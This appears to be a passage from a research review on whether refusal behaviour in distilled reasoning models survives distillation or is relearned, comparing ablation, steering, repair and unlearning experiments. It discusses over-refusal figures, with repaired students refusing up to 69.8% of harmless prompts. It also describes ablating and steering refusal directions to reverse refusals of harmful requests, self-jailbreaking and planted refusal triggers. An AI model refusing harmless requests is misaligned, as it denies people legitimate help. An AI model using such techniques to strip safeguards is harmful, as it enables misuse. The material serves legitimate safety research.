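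A single direction may not be enough in larger reasoning models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) ablated one, three and five directions in Qwen3-8B, which raised attack success from zero to 20%, 62% and 73% respectively. Ablating random directions had no effect. Yet Yamaguchi and colleagues removed most refusals in the same model with single directions, so the number needed seems to depend on the prompts and on how researchers compute the directions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that several distinct directions work about equally well.

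### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or regenerated

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues separated the effect of the refusal direction from the effect of the written reasoning. They steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal at one layer on 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests that it had refused. They kept the model's original chain of thought in some runs, deleted it in others, and had the model write a new one under steering in a third set.

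| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | Template-end direction | 39% |
| Original | Direction from the end of the reasoning | 43% |
| Removed | Template-end direction | 70% |
| Regenerated under steering | Template-end direction | 94% |
| Regenerated under steering | None | 48% |

The student's internal signal and the text of the original reasoning both made refusal more likely. With the original reasoning in place, steering changed only the signal, and most refusals remained. When the student rewrote its reasoning under steering, the text changed too, and nearly all refusals disappeared.

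The last row shows the effect of the reasoning text alone. The student answered without steering after being given reasoning it had written under steering, and it still refused about half of the requests. Unless many of those chains of reasoning were ambiguous, the student must form part of its refusal signal from the request itself, even after reasoning that leads towards compliance. The identity theft example, in which the reasoning alone determined whether the student refused, therefore does not represent all requests.

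The 70% is harder to interpret, because the experiment didn't test the student with its reasoning removed but without steering. The student had refused every request with its reasoning in place, so removing the reasoning could only raise compliance, and some of the rise may not be due to steering.

The student's refusal of all 100 requests at the start is also odd, because JailbreakBench has only 100 misuse requests in total and Yin and colleagues measured a 32% attack success rate for the same student on it. Different judges or sampling settings may explain the discrepancy. The judge that Yang, Meier and colleagues chose also mistook about one in six refusals for compliance in a check on 50 hand-labelled answers. Neither problem probably explains the gap between 39% and 94%.

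Yang, Meier and colleagues' template-end direction was much more effective than the one Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated in the same student, possibly because they found it by comparing refused harmful requests with harmless ones. The direction may therefore represent harmfulness as well as refusal, and steering against it may weaken the student's representation of a request as harmful. If so, the 94% result shows that the student needs at least one of these signals to refuse, but doesn't show whether it needs harmfulness, refusal or both.

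### Did refusal survive, or did the student relearn it?

Two explanations fit these results. The starting model's refusal mechanism may have survived distillation, but the newly learned reasoning sometimes prevents it from working. Or the student may have learned a new refusal pattern by imitating its teacher.

The first explanation requires a starting model that could refuse. R1-Distill-Llama-8B began as a base model, and some base models do refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, refusal directions from the chat models also controlled refusal in the base models, so chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. Distillation could have done the same in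 the R1 students.

The third pair looks more like relearning. Meta trained LLaMA 1 7B almost entirely on text from before ChatGPT's release. Its chat version, Vicuna 7B, learned from conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared, so it is a student trained on a teacher's text. Ablating Vicuna's own refusal direction worked, but ablating the base model's direction in Vicuna did not. Refusals also changed from short, blunt statements to long moral explanations. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 is a weak model, which could account for the difference.

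Some refusals in R1 students must come from distillation, because the starting model does not refuse the same topics. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for topics that the 70B R1-Distill student refuses and found many that are politically sensitive in China, such as human rights and Taiwan. The starting model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers questions on these topics.

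These political refusals also look different from refusals of harmful requests. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 32% of politically sensitive prompts and 23% of harmful ones. The model skipped its reasoning in 97% of the political refusals but only 19% of the harmful-request refusals. The study identified refusals by stock phrases, and when Yang, Meier and colleagues checked that method, it caught only 36% of the Llama student's refusals. Refusals that follow reasoning probably vary more in wording, so the real difference in how often the model skips reasoning may be larger.

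Cyberey and Evans also found a direction for skipping the reasoning. In their examples, steering against it made the student reason about the forbidden subject and answer. But skipping the reasoning does not by itself cause a refusal. When Rager and colleagues forced an empty chain of thought on 100 harmless requests, the 70B student refused only three.

A student can learn such a pattern from very few examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers, the student censored its responses to 95.5% of 200 new prompts on the subject. With only ten, all ending in the same refusal sentence, it censored 98.5%. DeepSeek's set of about 800,000 samples could easily contain that many refusals.

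Refusals that do not appear in the training text are less likely to pass to the student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers with a planted habit of refusing prompts that contain a trigger. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused 1.7% of these prompts, compared with 2.2% for untrained models. Students that learned from the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5%. DeepSeek used only text, so any refusals its students copied from R1 probably appeared in the training examples.

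The two explanations are compatible, since a student could learn from its teacher what to refuse and still use its starting model's way of refusing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already refuse, so the ten examples in *R1dacted* may have taught it to apply its existing refusal mechanism to a new topic.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found something similar for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. A direction from the base model Llama-3.1-8B makes R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtrack but does not make the base model do so. Distillation seems to have repurposed an existing representation, and it may have done the same with refusal.

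For s1.1-7B and the student models of Budathoki and colleagues, the simpler explanation is that refusal survived distillation, since they started from models that refuse and their training data gave them few refusals to imitate. For the smaller R1-Distill models, imitation probably matters more, perhaps building on a weak tendency to refuse in the base model.

### Why steering towards refusal is weak evidence

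If adding the starting model's refusal direction made the student refuse, that would not show whether distillation had removed the student's own refusal representations or only suppressed them. The researchers would be supplying the signal, so the student could refuse without being able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Yong and Bach ran a similar experiment with a perceived-harmfulness direction in s1.1-7B.

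Cyberey and Evans steered eight chat models towards refusal on harmless Alpaca instructions. The average probability of refusal rose from at most 3% to between 47% and 100%. Kissane and colleagues got base models to refuse harmless requests in the same way.

A direction that makes a model refuse need not concern safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares safety refusals with refusals by models that lack the knowledge to answer. Directions from both kinds made models refuse prompts they would otherwise accept, most strongly in Llama models, and the direction influenced the reason the model gave. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* likewise shows that different refusal directions produce different styles of refusal. A student model could therefore still refuse under steering even if it had lost all knowledge of which requests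 to refuse.

Weak steering would be more informative if it restored refusals of harmful requests without causing refusals of harmless ones. Because the added vector would be the same in both cases, the difference would have to come from the student. This would show that information about harm reaches the part of the student that produces refusals, but not whether the student kept that link or relearned it.

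### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Researchers could build on Kissane and colleagues' exchange of directions between models by computing a refusal direction in s1.1-7B and another in its starting model, then ablating each in s1.1-7B on requests it still refuses. Both directions should remove refusals about equally well if the old mechanism survived, but only s1.1-7B's own direction should work if it relearned refusal.

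Tsatsos found that distillation also rotates unrelated directions, so the angle between the directions would not be enough. The test should also cover the reasoning, because the Llama student's most effective direction came from there. The starting model does not write long chains of thought, but running the student's chains through it as text would give activations at matching positions.

A failed exchange would still be ambiguous, because the old mechanism might have survived along a rotated direction. Training new students would avoid this problem. The researchers would distil the same teacher into a base model and its Instruct version, once with the teacher's refusals in the data and once without them:

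| Starting model | Teacher's refusals in the data | If refusal survives | If students imitate refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | No | Student often refuses | Student rarely refuses |
| Instruct | Yes | Student often refuses | Student often refuses |
| Base | No | Little change from the base model | Student rarely refuses |
| Base | Yes | Little change from the base model | Student often refuses |

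The first and last rows separate the explanations most clearly. If both of those students often refuse, both processes occur, and swapping directions between the students would show whether the processes lead to the same mechanism. Konig and colleagues ran a related experiment, but they varied only the teacher, not the starting model.

s1.1-7B already comes close to the first row, and it still declines a minority of harmful requests, as one would expect if part of the old mechanism survived.

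## What recovery with little safety training does and does not prove

A handful of safety examples can restore most of a distilled student's refusals. Several teams infer that distillation never removed the ability to refuse, because ten examples seem far too few to teach a model which requests are harmful. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, conclude from such a result that safety training may mainly activate knowledge the student already has. Yin and colleagues instead started from a probe, which suggested that the intention to refuse persists in students until the end of their reasoning, so they expected a small set of well-chosen examples to be enough for a repair.

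If refusal survived distillation, recovery should be fast. But fast recovery is only good evidence of survival if it would be unlikely otherwise:

odds of survival after seeing fast recovery = odds before × P(fast | survived) / P(fast | lost)

Suppose recovery is fast 95% of the time when a student's refusal representations have survived distillation. If it is fast only 5% of the time when they have been lost, seeing fast recovery moves the odds that they survived from even to 19 to 1. If it is fast 80% of the time when they have been lost, the odds move only to about 1.2 to 1, and fast recovery is nearly useless as evidence. The published experiments measure how fast students recover, but not how fast a student without any surviving refusal representations would learn to refuse.

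### Preventing the loss

Yong and Bach took 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 prompts with answers that reason from written safety policies. They added them to the 1,000 science and puzzle problems used to train s1.1-7B and repeated the training from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The new student's attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B, and its reasoning scores did not fall.

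The protection extended to attacks not included in the 50 examples. When the testers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for s1.1-7B. On WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts, the rates were 19.7% and 90.7%. A Llama student showed a similar difference on StrongREJECT, where attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time when its training included the 50 examples and 81.7% when it did not.

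The safer student in this experiment was a different model from s1.1-7B, which was not trained any further. The student was trained to reason and to refuse in the same run, so its refusals may never have weakened, and the experiment does not show a repair, though it is often cited as one. The result is useful to developers, who can apparently avoid most of the damage with 50 examples, but it is not evidence about what s1.1-7B kept.

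### Repairing a finished student

Xie and colleagues started from the finished student model, s1.1-7B, and fine-tuned three copies of it, each on ten examples from a different safety dataset. DirectRefusal pairs harmful requests with a short fixed thought and a refusal. STAR-1 examples contain reasoning based on policies, and R1-ACT examples include an assessment of whether the request is harmful before the answer.

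| Model | JailbreakBench, safe answers | StrongREJECT, safe answers | WildJailbreak, safe answers | XSTest, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 97.0% | 94.6% | 56.8% | not reported |
| s1.1-7B | 28.0% | 38.0% | 48.8% | 0% |
| + 10 from DirectRefusal | 96.0% | 87.9% | 85.6% | 48.2% |
| + 10 from STAR-1 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 69.8% |
| + 10 from R1-ACT | 93.0% | 75.4% | 96.8% | 56.2% |
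| + 1,000 from DirectRefusal | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 50.2% |
| + 1,000 from STAR-1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.6% | 50.8% |
| + 959 from R1-ACT | 97.0% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 18.8% |

*Results of Xie and colleagues. The last column is 100% minus their rate of avoiding wrongful refusals.*

Ten safety training examples worked nearly as well as a thousand on the three harmful benchmarks. This is the clearest demonstration of fast recovery in a student whose starting model is known to have refused.

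Yin and colleagues repaired R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning them on 700 examples. They chose these from about 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples, taking the ones where the refusal score fell most between the reasoning and the answer. Attack success on JailbreakBench dropped from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama student and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen student. Training on all 40,000 examples gave 2.5% and 1.0%, and training on 5,616 examples picked by a safety classifier gave 4.0% and 1.5%. Training on the 700 examples lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by one point or less.

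The paper does not report a run with 700 randomly chosen examples, so its results show that 700 examples are enough, but not that the fall in the refusal score identifies especially useful ones. The paper also does not report how often the repaired students refused harmless requests.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) used an even smaller repair. It fine-tuned models on 100 to 1,000 harmful examples, then restored their refusals with a single safety example. Examples written by different models worked about equally well, with attack success varying by only 1 or 2 points. One example cannot describe what is harmful in general, so that knowledge must already be in the model. But a short round of harmful fine-tuning changes a model much less than training on 800,000 reasoning examples does, so it may be easier to undo.

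### Training a student on its own refusals

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, trained the student on its own responses rather than outside examples. They placed an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the student that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. The student then wrote its reasoning and answer. They used a safety classifier to discard unsafe responses and trained the student on the rest with the instruction removed. The training data also included the student's ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

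| Student | HarmBench, harmful answers | StrongREJECT, harmful answers | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | XSTest, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.3% → 53.0% | 82.1% → 74.1% | 51.6% → 40.5% | 0.0% → 1.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.0% → 40.2% | 63.6% → 41.9% | 53.2% → 35.4% | 1.2% → 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 54.0% → 26.5% | 49.7% → 21.2% | 0.4% → 1.6% |
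| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% → 40.4% | 66.5% → 33.9% | 52.8% → 38.0% | 5.2% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 4.5% → 0.3% | 38.4% → 7.4% | 0.4% → 1.2% |

*Results of Lee, Park and colleagues, before and after training.*

The team hypothesises that the student can still recognise harm and reason about it, but that its habit of following instructions masks this ability. The results fit this hypothesis, and unlike the ten-example repairs, they came with almost no rise in wrongful refusals. But the instruction labels the prompt as harmful, so the student does not have to recognise this itself. It only has to follow the instruction and explain why one might refuse. A student with no refusal signal of its own could probably do that. It could then learn which requests to refuse from the training set, which pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with answers.

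One side experiment counts against the idea that the training only unmasks what the student already has. Its safety score is the average of the three harmful-answer rates and the wrongful-refusal rate, so lower is better. The score fell by 8.0 points when R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained on its own refusals and by 14.3 points when it trained on refusals written by Qwen3-1.7B. The student evidently learned something from Qwen3-1.7B's refusals that it did not learn from its own.

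The team also tried training without the instruction, sampling five answers per prompt and keeping a prompt only if all five were safe. This did not help Qwen3-8B, whose safety average (lower is safer) went from 19.6% to 21.3%, compared with 4.5% for the full method. The student may still have had safe answers of its own to learn from, because the filter discards nearly all the prompts it could still learn from and keeps those it already handles well. If the student answers a prompt safely half the time, the probability that all five answers are safe is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

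Removing the reasoning from the refusals did much more harm. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ended with a safety average of 44.4% (lower is safer), compared with 29.5% when the reasoning was included and 43.7% before any training. Training on refusals without a chain of thought therefore did not make this student safer. This agrees with the evidence that refusal in R1-Distill models depends heavily on the reasoning, although removing the reasoning slightly helped Qwen3-0.6B.

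### Why the number of examples is a poor measure

The same student can need very different amounts of training to recover refusal, so the speed of recovery does not reliably show how much refusal it had kept. Xie and colleagues restored refusal in s1.1-7B with ten examples when they trained all its weights. When they used a form of LoRA, training on the complete DirectRefusal set left all three safety scores unchanged, and the adapters had apparently hardly changed the model's behaviour. After the student had rewritten the same examples in its own words, LoRA training raised its average safety from 38.3% to 98.7%.

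The LoRA experiments of Lee, Park and colleagues support the same point with different students. Training on the 1,000 STAR-1 examples cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 54.0% to 3.5% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but only from 63.6% to 47.9% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 82.1% to 77.0% in the 1.5B student. All three students began as base models with no documented safety training, so differences in surviving safety training probably don't explain these results. Model size, pretraining data and the match between the examples and the student's own style are more plausible explanations.

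A count of examples is therefore only meaningful next to another model trained in the same way.

### What came back differs from what was lost

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave safe answers to 56.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts. s1.1-7B, which was trained from it, gave safe answers to between 85.6% and 98.4% after training on ten safety examples. s1.1-7B cannot recover resistance that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never had, so at least part of the added resistance must come from the ten examples.

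Much of that caution is indiscriminate. Before the repair, s1.1-7B gave safe answers to 28.0% of JailbreakBench requests and refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts, a difference of 28.0 points. After ten STAR-1 examples, it gave safe answers to 98.0% and refused 69.8% of the harmless prompts, a difference of 28.2 points. By this rough measure, the student became far more willing to refuse but no better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. XSTest prompts deliberately use alarming words, so the difference would probably be larger with ordinary harmless requests. The difference on the same two benchmarks was 47.8 points after ten DirectRefusal examples and 36.8 after ten from R1-ACT.

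Xie and colleagues call the effect "surface-level" safety. Students trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 often repeated stock phrases from the training data, and the ten R1-ACT examples all involved harmful requests. The full R1-ACT set also includes requests judged harmless in the accompanying reasoning, and it produced the best balance, with 97.0% safe answers on JailbreakBench and 18.8% wrongful refusals. Ten examples were enough to teach the students to refuse, but teaching them when not to refuse took many more, or at least a mix of harmful and harmless requests.

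The student that Yong and Bach trained on 50 safety examples also differs from a model that never lost its refusals. About 37% of its safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking, which should have largely disappeared if the examples had worked by removing the override. The examples seem instead to have strengthened the tendency to refuse until it outweighed the excuses for complying. Such a student could well start complying with harmful requests again if something weakened that tendency or strengthened the excuses.

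### How quickly a model could learn refusal from nothing

Refusing is unusually easy to learn because a model can give the same two sentences in response to any request, whereas each mathematics problem needs its own answer. A model that gives a stock refusal at the slightest sign of danger scores almost perfectly on a benchmark of harmful requests.

A model can learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without safety training. Lee, Lee and colleagues found that probes separate the two well in base models. Some base models also refuse about half of harmful requests without any chat training. A few examples could be enough to teach a student to use this distinction to refuse. This would look just like the return of an old refusal signal, even though the student would be connecting harmfulness to refusal for the first time.

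The model in Naseh and colleagues' experiment could already refuse other requests. The ten censored answers about Taiwan therefore show how quickly a model can extend refusal to a new subject, not how quickly it can learn to refuse in the first place.

Yin and colleagues write that a misaligned reasoning model is "not inherently incapable of safe behavior", which is surely true of the two students they repaired with 700 examples. But those students began as base models, so whatever the examples built on came from pretraining or from R1's answers, not from earlier safety training that distillation had suppressed.

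Lee, Park and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes the student has kept safety knowledge from earlier alignment, which may not hold for base models. Their R1-Distill students, which had no documented earlier alignment, improved less than Qwen3 models of similar size. For example, harmful answers on HarmBench fell by about half in the 8B Llama student and by about three quarters in Qwen3-8B. This is consistent with earlier safety training helping, but the two models also differ in pretraining, and Qwen3-8B was safer to begin with.

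### The missing control

Giving the same few safety examples to a matched model that never had safety training would settle the question. For s1.1-7B, the simplest version is to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on the same 1,000 reasoning problems, then repeat the ten-example repair with the same settings.

A base model also lacks ordinary chat training, which might make it learn to refuse more slowly for reasons unrelated to safety. A better control would be a base model trained on chat data with only helpful answers and no refusals. If s1.1-7B still learned faster than that model, the difference could be attributed to the refusals its starting model had learned.

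One could express the advantage as a saving:

saving = 1 − (examples the student needs) / (examples the control needs)

Both counts would be the number of examples needed to reach the same target, such as refusing 90% of harmful requests while refusing no more than 10% of matched harmless ones. If s1.1-7B needed 10 examples and the control needed 12, the saving would be 0.17, and fast recovery would tell us almost nothing about whether the earlier safety training had survived. If the control needed 500, the saving would be 0.98, which would be strong evidence that something from that training remained.

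The limit on wrongful refusals is essential because, without it, both models would probably learn to refuse everything, which is the quickest way to reach the target. The students that Xie and colleagues trained on ten examples would all far exceed a 10% limit on XSTest.

Researchers could also repair both models using examples of only one kind of harm, such as fraud, then test them on unrelated kinds, such as violence or self-harm. If refusal transferred well in s1.1-7B but poorly in the control, that would suggest that the old refusal signal, which covered all these categories, had come back. If it transferred well in both, that would suggest that knowledge from pretraining is sufficient. The published repairs do not report separate results for categories that the examples covered and those they did not. With only ten examples, a single unusual one could change the outcome, so each model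 would need to be tested with many random draws of examples.

Yong and Bach's Llama experiment might come close to such a control if it started from a base model, but they name the starting model only as "Llama-3-8b", which could mean the base or the instruction-tuned version. The 50 examples were also, again, part of the original training.

### A case of real removal

Research on unlearning, which tries to delete a skill or body of knowledge from a model, already uses this kind of control. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on the English half alone. They call this second model the oracle and use it as the reference for a model that really lacks Korean.

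They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two models behaved almost identically. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and compared how quickly each learned it.

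The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the model that had started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. A second experiment gave the same result with multiplication and division in place of Korean, and addition and subtraction in place of English. The two imitators had behaved alike before the final training, so it was impossible to tell from their behaviour which of them still had the skill.

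The difference arises because the distillation loss depends only on the model's outputs. Once these match the teacher's, the loss no longer changes the weights. A small change that keeps the model's Korean mechanisms from affecting the output is enough to produce that match. The rest of those mechanisms remain unchanged, so further training on Korean only has to reverse the small change. A network with random weights has no such mechanisms. It learns only what it needs to imitate the oracle, which does not include competent Korean.

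The team also tested the cases in between by partly scrambling a model's weights before distillation:

θ(new) = (1 − α) · θ(old) + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model is lost. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the result is a new random network. The teacher was a model whose Korean or multiplication had been suppressed with a standard unlearning method. Scrambling the student's weights more made it relearn the suppressed skill more slowly, but it also took longer to regain its other abilities. An α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference for Korean, while multiplication and division required at least 0.55.

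Capability distillation removes whatever the student's training does not exercise when the student starts with fresh or heavily scrambled weights. The paper's title could suggest that this is true of distillation in general, but s1.1-7B, the R1-Distill models and the students of Budathoki and colleagues all kept their pretrained weights. In this they resemble the bilingual model that stopped showing its Korean without losing it. Suppression therefore seems more likely than removal in these models, at least for abilities that took a lot of pretraining to acquire, such as recognising harm.

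The comparison with refusal is weaker. Fast relearning was informative in the Korean experiment because the oracle learned Korean slowly. A language takes a lot of text to learn, but refusal may take only a few examples. An oracle for refusal might learn it as fast as s1.1-7B recovered it, but nobody has trained one to find out.

### Old compliance beneath new safety training

If distillation leaves old behaviour in the weights, a student trained to be safe should keep some of its old compliance with harmful requests. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, looked for this in small chat models trained for safety on the reasoning and answers of teachers, mostly R1-Distill models. The teachers received written safety policies with each prompt, but the students trained without them.

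The trained students were inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For a significant share of the prompts that a student had failed on a single attempt, more than half of the eight responses were safe. They then compared the trained student with its starting model on each response. On unsafe responses, the two models' token probabilities had a lower average KL divergence, and their activations at the final token were more alike, than on safe responses. They conclude that the unsafe responses come from the starting model.

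To apply this, they generated eight responses and chose the one whose final activation was least similar to the starting model's. This reduced attack success on three benchmarks by a relative 28–35% on average, while choosing at random made almost no difference. In students that had also gone through reinforcement learning, the reduction was 22–48%. Accuracy fell by a relative 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge.

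The selection method clearly works, but why it works is less certain. The students had learned to write long passages about safety policies, which their starting models would rarely produce. Responses with such passages are therefore less similar to the starting model's output, and they also tend to be safe. Similarity to the starting model may measure how much of the new style a response contains rather than where its harmful content comes from. Comparing safe and unsafe responses that reason about the policies at equal length would help distinguish these explanations. The starting models were also chat models that refuse many requests, so similarity to them is not in itself a sign that a response is unsafe.

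A student can tend both to comply and to refuse, and chance can decide which it does in a given response. Yong and Bach saw something similar within single responses, when their student excused a request and then refused it. Most of the repair studies collected only one answer per prompt, and a single safe answer can make a repair seem more complete than it is. Sampling many answers per prompt would show how often the student still complies.

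### Whether distilled safety withstands further training

A student can also lose safety it has just acquired. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well safety lasts after a student learns it from SafeLM-1.7B. This teacher was unusual because it learned about safety during pretraining, from web pages that its developers had rewritten into safer text, refusals and educational articles. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same design. In the main method, the student wrote responses and the teacher scored each token. The team then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K's school math problems.

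| Model | Attack success before GSM8K | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B with ordinary safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B with ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, SafeLM scoring its own responses | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, imitating SafeLM's responses | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, scored by an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% |

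*Averages over four benchmarks, reported by Shang and colleagues. The distilled students also had ordinary safety training.*

Before the mathematics training, all five models looked about equally safe. Afterwards, the most fragile had an attack success rate about twenty times that of the most robust. As in the Korean experiment, further training revealed differences that the models' earlier behaviour had not. The student that imitated SafeLM's finished responses lost its safety as readily as a model with only ordinary safety training. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by this kind of imitation, so any refusals they copied from R1 may be similarly fragile.

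In a tougher test, the team replaced part of the GSM8K data with unsafe question-and-answer pairs and measured attack success on separate unsafe questions. With no harmful data, attack success was 21.4% for the student whose own responses SafeLM had scored and 38.4% for the one with ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful data, the figures were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards the two students were about equally unsafe. SafeLM was much more robust, with attack success of 23.2% at 20% harmful data and 40.8% at 40%. SafeLM's student had therefore inherited some of its robustness to harmless training but little protection against deliberate attack.

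Another result complicates the rule that a student with its old weights quickly regains what it has unlearned. Shang and colleagues suppressed Zephyr-7B's knowledge of hazardous biology by distilling from a teacher that had never seen the subject in pretraining. After fine-tuning on GSM8K math problems, the student's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%. When they used a standard unlearning method instead of distillation, it rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. The student kept its pretrained weights, so distillation can apparently suppress knowledge in a way that withstands unrelated training. This test was much milder than the one Lee, Foote and colleagues used, because GSM8K contains no biology, whereas they trained their models directly on the missing skill.

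Besides measuring how quickly the repaired students recover refusal, researchers could test how well it survives further training. They could train the ten-example version of s1.1-7B again on harmless reasoning problems, alongside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the control model that had learned refusal from the same ten examples. The repaired student should lose its refusals about as slowly as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct if the old refusal signal had returned, but as fast as the control if the examples had only taught it a new behavior.
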